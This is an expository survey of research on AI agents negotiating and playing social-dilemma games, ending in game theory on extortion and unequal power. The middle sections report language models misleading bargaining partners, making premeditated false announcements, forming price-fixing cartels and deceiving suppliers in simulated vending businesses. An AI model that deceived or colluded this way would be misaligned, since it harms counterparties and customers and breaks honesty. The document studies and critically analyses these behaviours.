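Language models don't have to invent a language, so they can inform or mislead each other from the first message. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of them bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and the gap between them is the surplus they divide. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously send a message and a price. Once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices.

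In some games one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then rated how honest the informed agent had been about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helpfulness against its own interest. It also rated how readily the uninformed agent believed what it was told, on a similar scale. These are the results for untrained models when the seller was the informed side:

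| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Seller's share of surplus | Buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 28% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 29% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 33% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 42% | 58% |

The shares add up to less than 100% where some games ended without a deal. A score near 1 means the claims were misleading but technically true. The sellers misled buyers who were inclined to believe them, but still got the worse price. When the buyer was the informed side, sellers did better.

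Agents that didn't know their opponent's limit seem to have bargained harder as a result. In about two thirds of games they opened with a price beyond that limit, which informed agents rarely did. The informed agents, knowing that a deal was possible, gave way more easily. Misleading messages therefore brought these models little benefit, and profit is a poor explanation of why they sent them.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, without ever rewarding deception. Trained as a buyer against an untrained seller, the model moved prices in its favour by 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained as a seller, it moved prices by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading.

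When the researchers removed the messages, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the surplus to 1%, so almost all of that advantage had come from what it wrote. The trained seller kept its price advantage but closed only 2.5% of deals, down from 63%. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the agents reached fewer deals than untrained ones and lost up to 14% of the total surplus.

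This is fairly direct evidence that training for profit can produce dishonesty. The effect also appeared with goods in three higher price ranges, and a second judge model's ratings also showed a fall in honesty. But the researchers trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Agents also kept no memory from one negotiation to the next, so a lie could not damage their reputation. Theory predicts dishonesty under those conditions, and the experiment does not show whether repeated dealings would have prevented it.

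### Does lying pay, and does training increase it?

Other recent experiments suggest that the gains from lying are small. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between language models that ended in mutually beneficial deals. Each additional lie per message, relative to the other side, was associated with getting about 3 percentage points more of the gains from the deal. Models with better reputations tended to get a smaller share. For both lying and reputation, a difference of one standard deviation corresponded to a difference of just under 2 points in the share. These are correlations within single deals, so they do not count any later business that a good reputation might bring, or deals that lying may have prevented.

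In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid for contracts, and most deceived without anyone suggesting it. Telling them deception was allowed made their bids more deceptive but no more successful. When bidding lasted several turns, strong models won 80% of the time if the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% if they permitted it. Moderate deception may have worked better than frequent lying, although the change in instructions could have affected the bids in other ways.

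Training on a company's side of a conversation does not always have the effect Miceli-Barone and colleagues found. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave models an incentive to deceive without instructing them to. Training that favoured the company did not significantly increase lying, while training on honest answers significantly reduced it. This study used small-scale training on selected examples, with only a few open models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead rewarded profit directly, which lets a model discover any tactic that raises profit.

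A third kind of training, on answers graded for deception, did not clearly change how often the models lied when they had an incentive. But their lies succeeded more often in a set of control conversations, a change that counting lies would have missed. The other party's initial trust in a model had little effect on how often the model lied, but it strongly affected whether the lie was detected.

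## Language-model agents that announce a move and then choose

Because announced moves are easy to check, Shi and colleagues could measure how often language models break promises, first in one-round games and then in ten-round games.

### Six games with assigned announcements

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models on six games, in groups of three to five players:

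- **Diner's Dilemma.** Players split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and adds 2 to the bill. The expensive dish is worth 10 and adds 8.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma.** A volunteer earns 0. The other players earn 1 each if somebody volunteers and lose 5 each if nobody does.
- **El Farol Bar.** Going to the bar earns 10 if fewer than half the players go, and loses 5 otherwise. Staying at home earns 0.
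- **Tragedy of the Commons.** Each player catches up to five fish and keeps them, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player.
- **Public Goods.** Each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- **Weakest Link.** Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own.

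The researchers told each model what the others had announced and what it had supposedly announced itself, although it had not written that announcement, and then asked for its move. On average, the models broke 56.6% of the announcements attributed to them, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Shi and colleagues sorted the breaches into four classes, assuming that everyone else would do as announced. The last column shows how often the models committed each class of breach when the game made it possible.

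| Class | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win: the speaker gains and the group loses nothing | Two players announce that they will volunteer, and one of them doesn't | 72.9% |
| Selfish: the speaker gains and the group loses | A diner announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one | 38.4% |
| Altruistic: the group gains and the speaker doesn't | A diner announces the expensive dish and orders the cheap one | 27.7% |
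| Sabotaging: neither gains | The only player to announce that it will volunteer doesn't | 19.3% |

The models were therefore about twice as likely to take a harmless gain as one that hurt the group. Some of the sabotage may have been a gamble that another player would volunteer.

The headline rate of broken announcements, 56.6% across all nine models, is high largely because the models were assigned their announcements. GPT-5-mini broke 50% of its announcements in the games with two options and 83% in the games with six options. An agent that ignored its announcements would break them at the same rates, since its move would match by chance one time in two or one time in six. Its average over the six games would be 66.7%, not far above the rate for all nine models. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well, but a model that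 chooses its own announcement can avoid announcing a move it doesn't intend to make.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 breaches. For most models, more than half of the explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising payoffs without reflection. But the prompt called for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict and not mentioned it.

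### A private plan, an announcement and a move

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same games for ten rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. **Plan.** Each agent privately states the move it intends, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. **Announce.** The agents announce their moves in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements.
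3. **Act.** Each agent sees all the announcements, along with its own plan, and privately chooses a move.
4. **Rate.** Each agent sees what everyone did and gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, with a short comment. Its scores and comments appear in its next planning prompt.

The researchers used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They ran 18 conditions in which all five agents used the same model and 108 that mixed two models. They repeated each condition 20 times, which gave about 126,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

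The table shows the commitment-breaking rate in the unmixed groups. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaches that were premeditated, meaning the announcement already contradicted the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
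| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Each model's honesty varied widely. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, GPT's from 15.3% to 96.7% and Llama's from 10.1% to 98.6%. Of the three, Llama made the move it had announced most often in the Tragedy of the Commons and least often in every other game.

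In the Weakest Link, Claude's agents always kept their word, announcing and making the full effort of 5. This earned each of them 5 points, the most anyone could earn. An agent that made an effort of 4 instead would have earned 4. Because keeping their word also earned them the most points, their record fits an instrumental norm as well as a deontic one.

A premeditated breach is a lie as well as a broken promise. Most of GPT's breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma were not lies, because it announced the move it had planned and then chose a different one after hearing from the others. In 22% of Claude's turns in the El Farol Bar, it planned one move, announced another and then made the announced move, so it kept a promise it had not intended to keep.

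The models wrote these plans on request, and the plans may not reflect whatever process led to the move. The researchers also showed each agent its plan again before it acted, which could have made it more likely to follow the plan. The planning prompt had separate questions about the intended move and the announcement, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Every agent also had instructions to "maximize your outcome", and the rates might be different under other instructions.

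### How the rates changed over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues found four patterns over time:

| Pattern | Example | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 92–100% |
| Rapid fall | Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
| Gradual fall | Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% in the last |
| Rise | GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 38% at its peak, 33% in the last |

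Claude's agents quickly made fewer false announcements, but their payoffs don't support the idea that they discovered honesty pays. They averaged 2 points in almost every round, which is what each diner earns when everyone orders the expensive dish. In the first round they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Afterwards they still ordered the expensive dish but usually announced it, so they became more honest without cooperating more or earning more.

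A diner that plans to order the expensive dish gains from a false announcement only if it persuades others to order the cheap one. Once everyone has seen everyone else lie, an agent loses nothing by telling the truth. Mixed groups of Claude and GPT showed the same pattern. By the fourth round, both models truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, although each still earned 2 points. The trust scores therefore reflected how predictable the agents were, not how well they treated one another.

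In the Public Goods game, both models' agents became more honest, but only Claude's became more cooperative. GPT's promise-breaking rate fell from 97% to 5%, and its payoff settled at about 5 points, the amount each player earns when nobody contributes. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8% while its payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, which implies that its agents ended up contributing about two of their five tokens.

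Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT broke more promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma because it learned to take advantage of volunteers. If so, it did not succeed, because its agents' average score fell from −0.12 points in the first round to −1.53 in the last, while an agent that volunteered every time would have earned 0. Several agents may have backed out at once because each saw that others had offered to volunteer. Llama's agents coordinated even less well in their first round, when 98% announced that they would volunteer, none did, and all lost 5 points.

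The experiment did not train the three models between rounds, so it shows how already trained models respond to a record of past play, but not whether training on the payoffs would make them keep their promises.

### Broken announcements that harm nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Llama agents broke almost all their announcements. GPT's agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. Llama's agents did the reverse and earned 2.99 each, almost exactly what each of five diners earns when they all cooperate.

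A diner that orders the cheap dish loses 3.8 points, because it gives up 5 points of enjoyment and saves only 1.2 on its share of the bill. Each of the other four diners also saves 1.2 points. So each time a Llama agent broke its word, the other diners were better off than if it had kept it. Llama's agents still gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5. A reputation system that recorded only whether agents kept their word would have penalised the most cooperative group in this game.

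In the El Farol Bar game, Llama's agents also did the opposite of what they announced, saying they would go and then staying at home. This harmed nobody, but two of the five could have gone and earned 10 points each.

### Lasting gaps in mixed groups

When the researchers mixed models in the Diner's Dilemma, some models earned far more than others. The table shows average payoffs per round for groups in which one agent used a different model from the other four and announced first.

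| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent earned | Others earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. When the lone Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else's announcements, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

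Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to incompatible readings of the announcements. They say Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish regardless.

The paper's own figures fit this account poorly. The payoffs imply that the lone Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents, while the others almost never ordered it. But 79% of the GPT agents' announcements were false, compared with 14% of the Claude agents'. Llama therefore ordered the cheap dish more often among agents that usually announced, truthfully, that they would order the expensive one. It may simply tend to order the cheap dish, as it did when five Llamas announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. If so, getting the models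 to agree on what an announcement means would not close the gap.

One result suggests the opposite. When two Llamas joined three GPT agents, each Llama earned 2.85 points more than each GPT agent. These payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, which is so unlike their play in the other groups that the data may contain an error.

A gap in payoffs does not always mean that one agent exploited the others. In the El Farol Bar game, a lone Claude among four Llamas earned 7.40 points per round while the Llamas earned almost nothing, because the Llamas had stayed at home, which pays 0 whatever Claude does.

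### Cheap talk with a liar in the group

All the agents in those groups could choose whether to keep their word. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) instead included agents that always lied. Four players play a stag hunt, and each earns 10 points if all of them hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare always earns 3, but anyone who hunts the stag while another player hunts a hare gets nothing. Every player broadcasts one word before each round.

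The planted liar always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare. The table shows the share of the other agents that hunted the stag in each of the five rounds.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One agent that lied half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

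Most agents believed the first broadcast and reacted as soon as they saw the betrayal, but a large minority kept hunting the stag, which always earned them nothing because the group included a constant liar. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for good after the first betrayal, and models that did this averaged 2.42 points per round. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for the stag, and models that did this averaged 0.45. In the fifth round of one game, a Qwen agent reasoned that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust.

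The planted agents gained little by lying. The agent that lied half the time earned 2.64 points per round, compared with 2.37 for its partners, a difference that could be due to chance. It would have earned 3 by announcing that it would hunt hares and then doing so.

El Mir and colleagues also varied which broadcasts each agent could see, in groups with no liar. When they told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' broadcasts, the whole group hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same broadcasts without telling the agents, every group hunted the stag in every round. They conclude that cooperation fell because the agents knew broadcasts were hidden, not because they lacked the information. But the prompt that disclosed the restriction also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", so the wording alone might have made the agents more cautious.

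*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* reports that messages helped when no agent was set up to lie. Pairs of small open models played four games for ten rounds, and in half the pairs each agent sent one sentence before each move. Agents changed their move between consecutive rounds 18.9% of the time with messages and 63.8% without. With messages, both players also cooperated more often, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, depending on the game.

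That is weak evidence of promise keeping. Without messages, Qwen changed its move at every opportunity in 91.5% of its games, and it did this even in a game where cooperating always earned more. The messages may mainly have interrupted this habit of alternating. Unrelated text in place of a partner's message still reduced Qwen's expected amount of switching by about 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for the real message. For another model, Falcon, the unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real message did. Like CoopEval, the study measured the agents' moves but not whether those moves matched their messages.

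Across the experiments, non-binding messages can strongly affect language models, and the effect depends on the model and the wording. The results also broadly fit the theory of cheap talk, since GPT and Claude broke the fewest announcements in the Weakest Link, the game where the players' interests are most closely aligned.

### Lies and silence without instructions to deceive

None of these prompts told the models to lie. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) compared models with and without instructions to lie. Without them, all four models tested chose to deceive every time in a peer-evaluation game where they could have confessed instead. In a second game, which used cheap talk, models that chose to deceive succeeded at least 95% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often they chose to deceive.

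Agents can also mislead without making a false statement. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which secret impostors try to avoid detection by the rest of the crew. The impostors mostly gave evasive or ambiguous answers rather than outright lies. They did so more under pressure from other players, but it rarely helped them win. Because the game gives impostors a reason to hide their role, their conduct is weak evidence of how models behave when they have made a promise.

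In a two-player war game, *Age of LLM* (2026) found that models were less likely to announce that they were building a missile silo than to announce other routine actions. The prompt contained only the rules and did not suggest concealment. The models did openly announce 48% of their weapon launches, and they sent some message with every launch. The study does not claim that the silence about silos was deliberate. Either way, a measure of broken announcements would miss it because there was no announcement to break.

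### Agreements between simulated businesses

In these games, the researchers decide what agents can promise. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gives models more freedom in a simulation. Each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

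Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and two competitors each bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle and resold them. Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. It made 64 cents per bottle instead of the 65 cents it would have made at $2.15, but if customers always bought from the cheapest seller, it would have sold three times as many bottles until the others responded.

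Vending Times (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke eleven agreements in this test, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts do not show which model broke the largest share of its agreements, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break, and they do not show that breaking agreements increased earnings. Vending Times also reports that Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but this matches the figure that Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives for Claude running a machine without competitors.

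According to *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, language models bidding in auctions used a message channel to agree on price floors and enforce them, though their prompt did not suggest it. Keeping this agreement would have helped the sellers at their customers' expense, as with pricing programs that learn to collude.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these later models did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms a supplier had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, but since its rivals also deceived suppliers, its wins are not evidence that deception helps an agent win.

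Newer versions of Claude have not always been more honest than older ones. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 largely dropped deceptive negotiating tactics, but that they returned in Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its Arena games, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

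The models in *When Agents Lie* are also no longer the newest. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had the highest average balances in Andon Labs' tests of models that run a vending machine alone. Some new versions have behaved better than their predecessors and others worse, so the rates at which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke their promises are a poor guide to how their successors would treat the same promises.

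## Exploitation and unequal power

An agent can keep every promise it makes and still take most of what cooperation produces. In the five-round cycle described earlier, one player took seven-eighths of the gains, but such a cycle works only if both players expect it. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can force an unequal split on the other without any agreement, even though both have the same moves and payoffs.

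### A strategy that fixes the split

A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the payoff for mutual defection. An extortionate strategy makes the player's surplus a fixed multiple of its partner's, and this multiple is called the extortion factor.

Press and Dyson's example uses payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Player X aims for three times player Y's surplus. It cooperates with the probability in the second column, which depends only on the last round.

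| Last round (X, Y) | X's probability of cooperating | Change in X's cooperation | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| C, D | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column measures the change in X's cooperation, which is the new probability minus 1 if X has just cooperated and minus 0 if it has just defected. Over a long game, X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these changes average zero. Each entry in the last column is 26 times the entry in the third, so the last column also averages zero. X's average surplus is therefore three times Y's, whatever Y does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a general proof along these lines in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

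Y does best by cooperating in every round. X then cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven, so Y averages 1.91 points a round and X averages 3.73, more than the 3 X would get if both always cooperated. If Y defects often enough to halve X's surplus, it also halves its own. Remembering more of the past doesn't help Y.

X can't demand everything, though. As the extortion factor grows, X's best possible average approaches 4.33 points while Y's approaches 1, which Y could get by always defecting. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with an extortion factor of 1.

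### Why a learner gives in but a population does not

Extortion works well against an independent learner because the learner earns more by cooperating more with the extorter. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extorter using an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the learner ended up cooperating fully and earning 1.59 points to the extorter's 3.94, but Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

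A partner that realises X might change its strategy can also refuse to cooperate, at a loss to itself, until X offers a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal helps only if X responds to it. If X's strategy is fixed, the partner can only accept the terms or lose more.

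In a population, extorters also meet one another. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 from earlier sections, an extorter with a factor of 3 can cooperate five times out of seven after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The table shows long-run averages when nobody makes mistakes.

| Partner | Extorter earns | Partner earns | Two such partners earn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another extorter | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
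| Constant defector | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 2 each |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.47 | 1.16 | 2 each |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2 each |

An extorter never earns less than its partner, but two extorters earn only the payoff for mutual defection, because each holds out for three times the other's surplus and both can have that only when the surpluses are zero. Extorters therefore lose their advantage as they spread. In a population shared with unconditional cooperators, they level off at 40%. Win-stay lose-shift replaces them completely, because it earns more than they do both against extorters and against other win-stay lose-shift players.

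Extorters can still help cooperation get started. A lone win-stay lose-shift player among constant defectors averages 0.5 points, less than the defectors' 1, so it can't spread. Among extorters, it averages 1.16 points to the extorters' 1. Extorters earn the same as defectors, so they can become common among defectors by chance, and win-stay lose-shift can then take over. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of large populations, extorters helped cooperation start this way but never became the most common type.

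Very small populations favour extorters because a player's partners are also most of its rivals, so outscoring them matters more than earning a lot. Extorters can also last when they belong to a separate population from their partners and never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living in them, with the microbes adapting faster. The hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus because they were slow to respond to the microbes.

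### How people respond to extortion

People often refuse to go along with extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a program, without telling them what they were playing against. Half faced an extortionate strategy, and half faced a generous one that let them earn at least as much as the program. In both cases, the students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

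Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extorters and 68% against generous programs. The extorters outscored their partners but earned less than the generous programs. The harsher extorter averaged 19.2 cents per round, while its generous counterpart averaged 23.7 cents. A student who cooperated ten percentage points less against the harsher extorter gave up about 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Withholding cooperation therefore worked as a punishment, even though the game had no separate punishment option.

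Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) got the opposite result in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Their 64 students knew they were facing a computer and played 500 rounds. Against the extorter, cooperation rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. The extorter averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26.

Xu and colleagues changed both the length of the game and what the students knew, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. But their students already cooperated with the extorter in 56% of the first hundred rounds, while those in the earlier experiment cooperated only about 40% of the time by the end of their sixty rounds, a gap that extra time to learn can't easily explain. People may feel less need to punish unfairness in a machine, which can't resent them or learn from being punished.

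People also try to extort one another. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. Punishment can also fail to stop extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who could win a €10 bonus by outscoring their partners kept extorting when their partners punished them, and came out ahead only because of the bonus.

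### Learning agents that extort

Opponent-shaping agents learn to extort without anyone programming them to. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which introduced M-FOS, connects Press and Dyson's result to agents that learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained to shape independent learners got them to cooperate on unfair terms. The shaping agents' learned policies were close to extortionate strategies, while randomly chosen policies were not.

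These agents cooperate just often enough to keep their partner's cooperation worthwhile, because a partner that never gets anything for cooperating learns to stop. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that every shaping method it tested reached extortion-like play against independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma, and that shaping agents did the same in the Coin Game.

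*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* points out that an agent could refuse to be exploited if it understood what its partner was doing. Weis and colleagues found that two agents that both extort can also push each other towards fairer terms. This depends on the agents having similar abilities, because an agent that can shape its partner without being shaped in return has no such reason to become fairer.

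### When only one side can walk away

The players in those games all had the same options, but Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave some players more options than others in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. In each group, one "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. In some groups, the double player could also replace one of these partners every ten rounds with a third person, who earned nothing while waiting.

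The researchers classed double players as extorters if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still left the partners better off cooperating than not. Only 1 of the 17 double players who could not replace anyone was an extorter, compared with 13 of the 29 who could. In groups with replacement, extorters averaged 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1. Where the double player did not extort, both sides averaged 22.1 cents. Few partners resisted an extorter, and those who did were usually replaced.

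Because partners could be replaced, they could not punish extortion the way students had punished extortionate programs. Still, 16 of the 29 powerful players did not extort their partners, although doing so would probably have earned them more.

Power also affects whether an agent keeps its promise. At δ = 0.8, the promise-keeping condition g ≤ δc/(1 − δ) becomes g ≤ 4c, where g is the gain from a breach and c is the loss in each later round. If A gains 1 point by breaking its promise to B, it should keep the promise only while B can impose a loss of at least 0.25 points per round.

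Suppose B's cooperation is worth 1 point per round to A, and A then buys a machine that does nine-tenths of what B did. B still depends on A as much as before, but A now loses only 0.1 points per round if B refuses to cooperate, or 0.4 in total, so A does better by breaking its promise.

B might save the deal by accepting worse terms. Say it pays A an extra t points after each round in which A keeps its promise. A breach now gains A 1 − t points and loses it 0.1 + t in each later round, so A keeps its promise if

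1 − t ≤ 4(0.1 + t)

This holds once t is at least 0.12, but A can demand more because B still gains from the deal. B would gain 1 + t by defecting and not paying, and lose 1 − t in each later round, so it keeps its side as long as t is at most 0.6. A loss of power can therefore leave both sides keeping their promises on increasingly unfair terms, provided the payment is something A can't simply take.

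### A loss of power that both sides foresee

The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy kept its agreements until its partners were too weak to retaliate. Its partners did not anticipate this. If they had, they would have had less reason to keep the agreements themselves.

Suppose A and B both know that B will lose all its leverage in round 11. A will defect from then on, whatever B has done, so round 10 is effectively the last round. By backward induction, they won't cooperate in round 10 or in any earlier round.

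Uncertainty about when B will lose its leverage can prevent this. Let h be the probability that B loses its leverage before the next round, given that B still has it now. The probability of another round in which cooperation is possible is then 0.8 × (1 − h), which replaces δ. With a gain and a loss of 1 point each, this probability must be at least 0.5, so cooperation can survive if h is at most 37.5%.

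The same argument applies even if the exact date is uncertain, as long as both sides know that B's leverage will be gone by round 50 at the latest. It also applies if they know that h will rise above 37.5% in round 50 and stay there, because cooperation can't survive from that round on.

The argument also fails if B keeps enough leverage. If B can still impose a loss of 0.25 points per round after the shift, A's promise stays worth keeping and there is no last round of cooperation. A smaller loss may be enough if the two sides can move to an unequal deal, like the one with extra payments. A side that broke its promise before the shift could then be excluded from that deal.

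A side that expects to weaken may also attack first. Suppose B earns 2 points this round but will get nothing once A is stronger. If B fights now, it earns nothing this round and 1.5 points in each later round, for a discounted total of 6 at δ = 0.8. A could promise B 1.5 points per round after the shift, which would raise B's total to 8. But A would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger, so B fights. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in a 1995 article on the causes of war.

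### Unequal wealth and privileged enforcers

Inequality can also remove a player's reason to cooperate when nobody has the power to punish anyone directly. Oliver Hauser and colleagues modelled this in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), using a repeated game in which players put points into a shared pot. The players differ in how many points they have and in how much the pot grows for each point they contribute.

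In an example with two players, A and B have 10 points between them each round. A's contributions grow by 90% and B's by 20%, and the players then split the pot equally. If either holds anything back, the other stops contributing for good.

| A has | B has | Each earns if both contribute everything | Lowest δ that sustains this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7.75 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 3 | 8.45 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.05 | 0.98 |

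In the last row, B already has 7 points and earns only 7.05 by cooperating, so B would lose little if A refused to cooperate. Giving more to A, the more productive player, makes cooperation easier than dividing equally. Hauser and colleagues found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality of wealth can help when people differ in productivity. In their experiment, groups did best when the more productive people had more to contribute, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive people had more.

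Power can also support cooperation by giving some agents a reason to punish defectors. In a 2011 model by Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, some agents punish others for defecting while defecting themselves, and their position lets them escape much of the punishment. Suppose enforcement takes 0.4 points from an enforcer. An honest enforcer ends up 0.4 points behind a cooperator who leaves enforcement to others, while an enforcer who also gains 1 point by defecting ends up 0.6 points ahead of that cooperator. Corruption can therefore solve the second-order free-rider problem, in which cooperators do better by leaving punishment to others, because corrupt enforcers gain more from their position than they lose by punishing.

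In the resulting population, most members cooperate because they fear punishment, and a privileged minority does not cooperate at all. For both groups, the rule is a means to their own ends. It also fails as a norm against exploitation, because those who enforce it get part of their payoff from those who follow it.

### Bosses and kings

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) tested what people do with this kind of power. Groups of four shared a pool of $120 and played once. Each person could take up to $30, in multiples of $3. Every $3 taken was worth only $1 to the taker, and the group split the rest equally.

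Taking $3 therefore gained a person 25 cents, the extra dollar minus a 75-cent share of what had been in the pool, while each of the other three lost 75 cents. The groups came in three kinds:

- **Equals.** All four chose at the same time.
- **Boss.** Three people chose first. The boss saw their choices and then took up to $30.
- **King.** Three people chose first. The king saw their choices and could then take everything that remained.

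If $60 remained, a king who took it would get $20 instead of a $15 share. He would gain $5, and the others would lose $45 in total.

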